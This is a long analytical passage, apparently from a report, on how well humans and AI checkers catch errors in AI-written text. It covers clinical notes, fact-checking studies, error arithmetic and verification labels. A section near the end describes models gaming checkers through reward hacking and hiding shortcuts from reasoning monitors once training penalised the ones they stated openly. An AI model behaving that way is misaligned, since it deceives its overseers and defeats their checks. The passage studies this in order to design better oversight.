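### What human reviewers catch

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, studied physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some of which contained planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, who collected published figures on human reviewers, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and roughly the same share of the omissions. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that most of the physicians missed critical mistakes.

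The physicians were about equally poor at detecting omissions and false additions, whereas most model checkers are much worse at detecting omissions than false additions. The best omission checkers still detected about as many omissions as the physicians did, though on different texts.

Other studies in the collection give higher figures:

| Reviewers and task | Result |
|---|---|
| Physicians reading AI-drafted messages without a source document | About 25–33% of planted errors caught, omissions included |
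| Clinicians with the source document beside the text | 50.4% of omissions caught |
| Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports | 42–92% of omissions caught, 61.8% on average |
| Two physicians deciding whether a clinical text contains an error | 81% and 69% of verdicts correct |

The radiologists had an easier task because readers could detect the missing words from the report alone. Fox and colleagues call the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound. They give detection rates but no false-alarm rates, so it isn't clear how many correct passages the same reviewers would have flagged.

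The two physicians in the last row can be roughly compared with a model. They worked on MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts that each contain either one wrong statement or none. Fox and colleagues ran their best ordinary checker on 300 MEDEC texts. With a threshold that flagged 10% of the 144 error-free texts, it caught 51.3% of the 156 texts with an error. It therefore classified about 210 of the 300 texts correctly, or 70%, which is close to the weaker physician's score. The physicians and the checker were tested on different samples, and a different threshold would change the checker's score.

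Experts also overlook errors they aren't looking for. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked scientists to review answers about their own papers, the scientists rarely noticed invented citation details. One spotted them only because the answer got their own name wrong. When the experts worked through a written list of error types, particular kinds of hallucination were among the errors they found most often.

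### People and a model on the same sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and a model judge the same 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The 475 human raters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and could research each sentence online. The model split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times per sentence, and the most common verdict became its final answer.

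Jain and colleagues measured the model's confidence as the share of the 50 runs that agreed. They then tried a mixed system that kept the model's verdict when confidence was above 0.62 and used the human raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences.

| Rater | Correct, all 1,918 sentences | Correct, the 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% | Not given |
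| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Mixed system | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The people were less accurate than the model overall, but 10.8 points more accurate on sentences where the model's repeated answers disagreed. Those sentences made up about 15% of the total, so having people judge them instead raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. Ding found that agreement between repeated answers is a weak sign that a model is right, but in this test it was good enough to identify sentences on which people did better.

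The raters were not professional fact-checkers, and specialists might have scored higher than the model. The correct labels also came from people, though more careful ones. The model's score of 87.7% therefore measures its agreement with careful raters, which was higher than that of typical raters.

### Clinicians' notes as an answer key

If human reviewers miss errors, expert-written texts probably contain errors too. This matters because many tests score an AI-written clinical note by comparing it with a clinician's note on the same consultation.

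The audit that led Fox and colleagues to build their own test pairs covered two public collections. PriMock57 contains recorded British consultations with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench contains simulated American ones. A language model, instructed to accept fair paraphrases, compared each note with its transcript. It classed discrepancies as material if they could change how somebody understood or managed the patient.

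| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Notes audited | 53 | 45 |
| Notes with a material discrepancy | 53 | 45 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Total material discrepancies | 566 | 320 |
| Missing facts | 310 | 185 |
| Errors | 139 | 57 |
| Unsupported statements | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertainty turned into certainty | 57 | 36 |

In one example of the last kind, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

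A test that treats clinicians' notes as the truth can penalize good work. If a patient mentions an allergy and the clinician's note omits it, an AI note that records the allergy appears to have invented it, while one that omits it matches the reference. If the clinician wrote down the wrong dose, an AI note with the right dose loses points. Automatic checkers lose points in the same way when a correct flag counts as a false alarm.

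The 100% figure reflects both imperfect notes and a strict auditor. One model made the judgments, and no person confirmed them. PriMock57's notes are brief by design, so many of the "missing" facts may be ones a busy clinician would reasonably leave out. After a model repaired all 98 notes, 17 still failed the strictest check.

The standard used to judge notes can affect the measured error rate more than the quality of the notes does. In a companion study of 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict a standard the team used. An error rate for a person or a checker therefore means little without a definition of what counts as an error.

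### Written rules help the weakest checkers most

In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether written definitions could bring model verifiers' decisions closer to those of experts. Their system turns papers on perovskite solar cells into records with 97 fields, such as the order of a cell's layers. Experts filled in the records for 100 papers and settled their disagreements before any verifier ran. A second collection covered 50 more papers.

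For each field, a verifier compared the value another model had extracted with the experts' value and decided whether they matched. The written rules required it to accept chemical synonyms, compatible units and small numerical differences, and to reject reversed ratios, reordered layers and values taken from a different device.

Yao and colleagues compared three OpenAI models with the experts on 3,400 decisions. Without the rules, the models agreed with the experts most of the time. With the rules, they disagreed with the experts on only a few decisions per thousand, and agreement increased most for the weakest model.

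They then tested ten smaller open models from four families. The rules improved nearly all of them. In three of the four families, the smallest model with the rules beat the largest model without them.

For these ten models, the reference labels came from o3, one of the OpenAI models, which applied the same rules. Experts had audited o3, which limits the risk that its labels were badly wrong. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that closer agreement may partly reflect the small models' adoption of o3's conventions. Most of the comparisons were also easy. About 89% of the pairs with two values to compare were matches, so a verifier that accepted every pair would have been right that often.

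The rules mostly corrected verifiers that were too strict. Nearly every changed decision went from rejection to acceptance, typically because the same value appeared in different words. Two models were too lenient and accepted wrong values, and the rules didn't help them. A rule that "launch" and "start-up" mean the same thing would prevent false alarms on attestation text, but it would not stop a lenient checker from accepting sentence 3 of the sample answer, which claims that the code has not changed since start-up. That requires a rule about what to reject, such as one saying that a measurement taken at launch never supports a claim about later changes.

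Comparing a value with the experts' answer is much easier than deciding whether a new claim is true. The result supports giving checkers written rules, but it doesn't show that a small model can replace an expert who has no answer key.

### What an automatic verdict does to a reviewer

A person often makes the final decision after seeing the checker's verdict, and may rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports experiments on models, but it also summarizes earlier research on people, which found that they follow wrong advice from an automatic aid and miss problems that the aid did not flag. When a checker wrongly passes a claim, the reviewer may therefore miss the error too.

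Jain and colleagues took the sentences where a model was least confident and tested ten ways of showing its work to human raters. When raters saw the model's verdict, confidence and explanation, they relied on the model too much. When they saw only search results and selected quotations, they did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong. This kind of help raised the accuracy of the combined system of model and raters from 89.3% to 91.3%.

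As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pointed to an answer made them less accurate. A display that works for new reviewers may therefore need retesting after they have used it for a while.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar split on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Assistance that showed people the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had got right. On the 76 it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance. People who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

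Explanations can make people check less. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims each. Participants could accept each verdict or call for more research. Everyone saw a certainty score and could open two pieces of evidence on the same screen. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty.

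Participants rated the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the evidence less often when they also had an explanation, and those with more trust in the system relied more on the explanations. This is a problem if the explanations are false, as GPT-5's often were in Verma's test. Jain and colleagues cite a study of disinformation in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

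How the evidence is presented probably matters too. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one linked source only 22–28% of the time. In their own untimed trial sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict. The team then limited participants to five minutes per claim and changed the question so that they would pay attention to the AI. Reviewers with a long queue may read less evidence than the participants did.

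These studies support showing reviewers the evidence and asking for their own judgment before they see a verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. Urging people to concentrate is a weaker remedy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI systems that write code, says this "treats attention as a personality trait" and recommends making it easier to check work than to accept it uncritically.

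There is little evidence on the case that matters most for high-risk text, in which a specialist reads a long document that a checker has passed. Jain et al. and Warren et al. mostly tested non-specialists on single sentences or short claims. Neither experiment tested whether a checker's approval makes people less likely to notice a missing caveat.

### Cost, fatigue and disagreement

A person takes far longer than a model to check a text. Jain and colleagues' raters averaged 25.2 sentences an hour, or about 2.4 minutes per sentence, so twenty claims would take 48 minutes. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that would cost about $16, compared with 50 cents for twenty separate checks at the GPT-5.5 prices given earlier. Using several raters for a majority vote multiplies the human cost, and specialists cost more. The gap narrows when the model has to search the web and answer 50 times, as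 it did in that study.

Organizations tend to review only a sample. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians who used an AI scribe for two months. The physicians formally evaluated 356 of the 7,545 notes, or 4.7%. They may well have read the others before using them, but without the same structured review.

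Careful review can also use up the time AI saves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds a message, but that reviewing and editing may offset this. A physician who spent two minutes checking each sentence would lose more time than the draft saved. An analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that drafts could even add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing burden*.

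Reviewers may tire, but these studies did not measure fatigue, and Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice. There is some evidence that haste matters. Fox's blind grading of the facts behind the pipeline's flags took only about 20 seconds per fact, although each came with a full transcript. Fox raised some grades to "critical" only after seeing the model's reasons. One of these grades was for a two-day cough, which looks minor alone but, together with signs in the patient's calf, suggested a blood clot in the lung. The model's reasons may have corrected a hurried judgment or unduly influenced it.

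Reviewers also disagree with one another, and how much depends on the task. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman, Liu and colleagues (2026) in which ten clinicians judged whether an automatic checker's flags were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was only fair, at 0.24 where 1 is perfect, and the checker disagreed with them no more than they did with one another. GANDR's two law-trained annotators, by contrast, agreed with each other far more often than the checker agreed with them.

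In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people and a model judged 60 answers from an AI application. The model's agreement (kappa) was 0.444 with one person and 0.149 with the other, so how well it appeared to judge depended on which person it was compared with.

Even when people and a checker review the same texts, it can be unclear which is right. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes and an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the program may have flagged harmless differences. To settle this, someone would have to check the disputed notes against an agreed definition of an error. The researchers in both studies worked for vendors of such tools, which is another reason for caution.

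### What people still have to do

People still do some tasks, such as setting the criteria, including which caveats matter, because they can't settle them by consulting a reference text. In VerifiedLab, experts still write the rules, settle the reference records and audit the verifier. Yao and colleagues suggest accepting simple values automatically and leaving the hardest fields, such as multi-step procedures, to experts. They have not tested that division of labor from start to finish.

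Human experts may also be better at judging whether a source deserves trust. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study tried to judge this even though the researchers had hidden the sources' names. A model can classify a page as a news site or a company page, but an expert may also know that a laboratory's results have failed to replicate or that a vendor's statement covers only its newer chips.

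Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, propose a division of work for medical journals:

| Question | How far automation can go | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Far, if it has an identifier | Editorial office |
| Are its details right? | Far, if the records are complete | Editorial office or copyeditor |
| Does it support the claim? | A little to moderately far | Editor and peer reviewers, with an expert if needed |

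To answer the last question, the reviewer has to compare the patients, treatment, outcome and strength of the conclusion with those in the claim. Jung and colleagues have not yet tested how accurate the workflow is, or how much work and how many false alarms it would create.

A human reviewer may also notice that someone asked the wrong question. The engineer in the running example asked whether attestation makes it safe to use a language model on a rented server. If the worry is that the provider's staff might tamper with the machine, a better question is whether to use that provider at all. A checker that tests each sentence of the answer could pass an accurate text without raising this question. A model could raise it if asked for advice on the decision, but that is a different task from checking claims.

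A person, not the software, has to be accountable for the result. In the *Fletcher* case, the court ordered the lawyer to pay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends making a named person responsible for the final verdict. That person needs enough time and access to the evidence to reject the text. Otherwise, their sign-off makes them responsible for the text but doesn't provide another check on it.

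## How much does a flag or a pass tell the reader, and in what order should checks run?

The chance that a flagged text is faulty, or that a passed text is sound, depends on how common the fault is as well as on the checker's detection rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 texts and 100 of them lack a caveat they need. That proportion is plausible. Fox and colleagues report that, in the companion study of 565 notes by commercial AI scribes, a strict panel confirmed an omission in 87 notes (15%).

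### The arithmetic of rare errors

The evolved prompt, the best omission detector in the tests on clinical notes, caught 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact notes. At those rates, it would flag about 37 of the 100 flawed texts and 56 of the 900 sound ones, so about 40% of its 93 flags would be correct. Of the 907 texts that passed, 63 (about 7%) would still lack the caveat.

The next table adds the pipeline that uses a separate question for each fact (24.6% detection, 2.7% false alarms) and repeats the calculation for a fault that is one-tenth as common. The frequency of the fault is assumed in both cases.

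| Checker | Flawed texts in 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Passed texts still flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved prompt | 100 | 93 | 40% | 7.0% |
| Pipeline | 100 | 49 | 50% | 7.9% |
| Evolved prompt | 10 | 65 | 5.7% | 0.67% |
| Pipeline | 10 | 29 | 8.4% | 0.78% |

When only 10 texts are flawed, fewer than four of the evolved prompt's 65 flags mark real omissions. Only 0.67% of the texts that pass are flawed, but that rate is low mainly because just 1% of all the texts were flawed before the check.

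A reader with a different guess about how common the fault is can use odds instead of a table. Odds are the ratio of flawed texts to sound ones, so 100 flawed texts in 1,000 give odds of 1 to 9.

odds after a flag = odds before × detection rate / false-alarm rate

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

A flag from the evolved prompt multiplies the odds that a text is flawed by about 6, and a pass multiplies them by 0.67. The pipeline's factors are about 9 and 0.77. A flag from either checker is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass. If 10% of texts are flawed, a checker with the evolved prompt's false-alarm rate would have to catch more than 91% of the omissions to bring the share of flawed texts among the passes down to 1%. Of the human reviewers described earlier, only the best of the twelve radiologists did that well, and on an easier task.

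A higher detection rate doesn't always make a pass more reliable. One of the simple yes-or-no designs caught 42.3% of omissions, more than the evolved prompt did, but wrongly flagged 32.1% of intact notes. In the example with 100 flawed texts, 8.6% of the texts it passed would be flawed, because its false flags remove so many sound texts from that group.

These percentages are imprecise because the pipeline's false-alarm rate comes from three wrong flags on 112 intact notes, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 7.6%. Across that interval, the share of the pipeline's flags that are right in the first example could range from about 26% to 75%.

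### Combining two checkers

Someone with two checkers can flag a text when either checker objects, or only when both do. If the checkers' errors were independent, the combined rates could be found by multiplying. Both checkers would miss an omission with probability 0.631 × 0.754 = 0.476, so at least one would catch it 52.4% of the time. The table applies this calculation to the 1,000 texts, of which 100 are flawed.

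| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Flags that are right | Passed texts still flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved prompt alone | 36.9% | 6.2% | 93 | 40% | 7.0% |
| Flag if either checker does | 52.4% | 8.7% | 131 | 40% | 5.5% |
| Flag only if both do | 9.1% | 0.2% | 11 | 86% | 9.2% |

Flagging a claim when any check raises an alarm increases both the share of errors caught and the share of correct claims flagged, while requiring checks to agree reduces both. The first rule suits high-risk claims, where missing an error usually does more harm than a false alarm.

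The real gain is probably smaller than the table suggests, because checkers tend to miss the same things. Fox and colleagues counted flags on flawed notes by consultation, since one consultation supplied several test notes. Both the evolved prompt and the pipeline flagged flawed notes from 52 of the 112 consultations, the evolved prompt alone from 25, the pipeline alone from 7, and neither from 28. If the two methods had been independent, with the same totals, both would have missed only about 17. Some of that difference arises because consultations with more flawed notes gave both methods more chances to flag one. But both methods are also known to miss facts that are omitted from their proper place and still appear elsewhere in the note. Song's two reviewers, used together, also missed more than independent reviewers would have.

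Requiring checkers to agree doesn't remove every false alarm, because checkers also raise the same false alarms. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges provided as much evidence as 2.18 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of those 51 cases, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there, so a person still needs to confirm a contradiction that every reviewer reports.

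These rules also apply when checks run one after another. If the second check reads only the texts that the first one flagged, the pair works as an agreement rule: it flags a text only when both checks do, so it can never catch more than the first check did. If the second check reads the texts that the first one passed, the pair flags a text when either check does. A quick early check should therefore never clear a high-risk claim, and any such claim it passes should go on to the next step.

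### A sensible order

The following order starts with the steps that use the fewest resources and that later steps depend on. This order is a judgment, since none of the studies described so far tested such a sequence from start to finish.

1. **Fixed rules and reference lookups.** They cost almost nothing and give the same result every time. The lookup also has to come before the support check, which needs the right document.
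2. **Support checks on high-risk claims.** Each one needs a model call, and the checkers in Leung and colleagues' test rejected many good citations, so running them on every harmless background fact would bury the editor in flags. High-risk claims that cite nothing should get a reference at this point, because without one there is nothing to compare them with.
3. **A reading of the whole text by a fresh session or another model.** This looks for contradictions. It works better after the support checks, whose verdicts often settle which of two conflicting sentences is right.
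4. **Closed questions on the required caveats.** The caveats a text needs depend on what it claims. If an editor has already narrowed "attestation proves that the model is safe" to a statement about which code loaded at launch, some of the warnings are no longer necessary. Asking earlier would produce flags for sentences that are about to change.
5. **A person.** The person reads every flag, a random sample of the passes, and every claim above a stated level of harm, whatever the checkers decided about it.

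Any correction is new text, so an edited passage should go through the cheap steps again.

Reading a random sample of passed texts is the only way to learn how much the checkers miss in use, though this step is easy to drop when time is short. Reading the flagged texts shows only what share of the flags is right. If 7.0% of passed texts are flawed, a reader who notices every omission would need a random sample of 42 for a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed text. A reader who catches half of the omissions, about what clinicians managed with the source document beside them, would need about 85 for the same chance. If only 0.67% of passed texts are flawed, even a perfect reader would need more than 440. Finding no errors in a sample of 50 is weak evidence that few passed texts are flawed, since the result is compatible with a rate of nearly 6%.

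Whoever sets up the checks should write down in advance the level of harm at which a person always reads the claim. On the five-point scale that Kartáč and colleagues use for veterinary answers, a clinic might send every claim scored 5, such as a drug dose, to a vet. Rating a claim's harm before checking it is safer than relying on the severity that a reviewing model assigns to its own findings. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other companies labeled 70.0% of their correct findings and 54.7% of their false alarms "major" or "critical". An editor who read only those findings would miss 30% of the correct ones and still have to read more than half of the false alarms.

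### The sample answer, step by step

The table, worked out by hand, shows what the sequence should find in the sample answer about attestation if every step works.

| Step | What it flags | What no step has flagged yet |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and lookup | The overstatement in sentence 1, the source in sentence 2 ("not found"), the missing caveat on side channels | Sentences 3, 5 and 6, the missing caveat on forged reports |
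| Support check, with the primer supplied for claims that cite nothing | Sentences 1, 3 and 6 | Sentence 5, the missing caveat on forged reports |
| Second reading | The conflict between sentences 4 and 5 | The missing caveat on forged reports |
| Closed questions on six caveats | All six caveats, as denied, absent or both stated and contradicted | A further error in sentence 1 |
| A person | The measurement may not cover the model at all, if the server loads it from disk after boot | |

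The person also has to decide that sentence 4 is right and sentence 5 is wrong, and replace the invented paper in sentence 2 with the primer.

For most of the faults, more than one automatic check can raise a flag. For example, if the second reading misses the conflict over physical attacks, the closed question on that caveat can still expose it. The invented source and the missing caveat on forged reports each have only one such check. If the lookup wrongly matches Harwick and Osei's paper to a real one, or if nobody put forged reports on the list of caveats, the fault reaches the person without a flag.

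### Why measured rates fail on real texts

All the arithmetic above uses rates from notes with one planted fault. Fox and colleagues also ran the same checkers, with the same thresholds, on 261 notes the three commercial scribes had written, none with a planted fault. The panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no fault in the other 174.

| Checker | Planted omissions: detected | Planted omissions: false alarms | Real notes: detected | Real notes: false alarms |
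|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

If the rates on real notes held for the 1,000 texts, 100 of them flawed, the evolved prompt would produce about 483 flags instead of 93, and only 18% of its flags would be right. But 2.9% of the texts it passed would be flawed, instead of 7.0%.

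The main reason is that real notes are less complete than the constructed ones. By design, an intact test note contained every fact on the audited list. Commercial notes leave out many small things, and the pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent per real note, compared with 1.1 in the test. This hurt the evolved prompt most, because its threshold works only if sound notes score exactly 10 out of 10. Between 90% and 94% of the intact test notes scored 10 in each run, compared with only 56% of the real notes in which the panel had found nothing.

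The false-alarm rates on real notes are upper limits, because some "false" alarms may have correctly flagged omissions that the panel missed. The detection rates are also hard to interpret, because the 87 notes contained 284 confirmed faults of all kinds and a score below 10 doesn't show which fault lowered it. The pipeline's flags, however, identify a specific fact. In 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, a rough comparison of wording matched at least one of these facts to an omission the panel had confirmed.

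Resetting the threshold helped. When the evolved prompt flagged only notes that scored below 8, it caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Fox and colleagues used the same notes to choose this threshold and to test it, so it may do worse on new ones. With the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A clinic that changes its scribe would have to set the threshold again, using carefully checked notes from the new product.

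The only way to learn a checker's detection and false-alarm rates on a given kind of text is to measure them on that kind of text, because planted errors don't mislead in a predictable direction. The paper reviewer that Teo and colleagues built did much worse on real flaws than on planted ones, whereas on the clinical notes detection and false alarms both rose.

### When the writer learns the checker

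Measured rates can also stop holding when the model that writes the text changes. A developer might train a model by rewarding it whenever its text passes a checker. The model can earn that reward by adding the missing caveat or by using any wording that the checker wrongly accepts, and training reinforces whichever it produces. Under the keyword rule for changes after launch, for example, "Nothing can change after launch" would earn the same reward as a correct warning, because both contain the words that the rule matches.

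Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that penalized shortcuts the model discussed openly in its reasoning. Such discussion fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to a passage from the same report, reproduced by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors so that they remain useful.

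A milder version of the problem can arise without training. Suppose a program has a model redraft an answer until the checker passes it, and every draft lacks the caveat. With the evolved prompt's detection rate of 36.9%, and if its verdicts were independent, at least one of the first three drafts would pass 95% of the time (1 − 0.369³). A pass would then be almost no evidence that the text includes the caveat. Verdicts on similar drafts are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but each extra draft still gives the checker another chance to miss the omission.

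Telling the writer which caveat is missing is safer than returning only a score, because it shows what needs repair. It also helps to keep one checker out of training and redrafting and run it only on the final text. If this held-out checker's flags become more common while the other checker's become rarer, the writer has probably learned to satisfy the other checker without fixing the faults.

### What a "verified" label should state

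Readers will probably take "verified" to mean that a text has no errors. In the first example, the label would go on 907 texts, and 63 of those lack a caveat they need.

Fox and colleagues list four questions to ask about any published evaluation of AI scribes, and they suit a label on a single text as well:

- Which kind of error did the check look for?
- What did it compare the text with?
- How many sound texts does it wrongly flag?
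- Which instrument did the checking, and can outsiders inspect it?

The last question matters because changing the instrument can change the result several-fold. An early version of their own panel confirmed 37.3% of the suspected faults put to it, and the final version confirmed 10.5%, though other things also changed between the two runs. In another study they cite, one model checked the same 100 notes for invented content under two definitions of an error, and the measured rates were 35.2% and 9.1%.

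A useful label therefore states what was checked, against what, with which error rates, and what the check left out. It also needs a date, since a new attack on a chip can make a correct statement about attestation false. For a repaired version of the sample answer, it might read:

> This text was checked on 3 December 2026. A program confirmed that the cited primer exists. A language model compared each claim with the primer and looked for six caveats on a list that an engineer had approved. The engineer read every flag. On clinical notes with planted omissions, similar caveat checks caught 25–37% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 3–6% of intact notes. Nobody has measured these rates on text about attestation. The check did not cover whether the primer is correct and current, whether the list is complete, or whether your server matches the description.

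This is long for a label, but a publisher can put the error rates and exclusions behind a link, as long as the visible part names the check. "Citations found" and "six caveats present" are short and describe the result. "Confirmed by ten AI models" is also short, but it suggests ten separate opinions. Hossain and colleagues measured the shared errors of ten open models acting as judges and found that even a unanimous verdict carried only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent verdicts.
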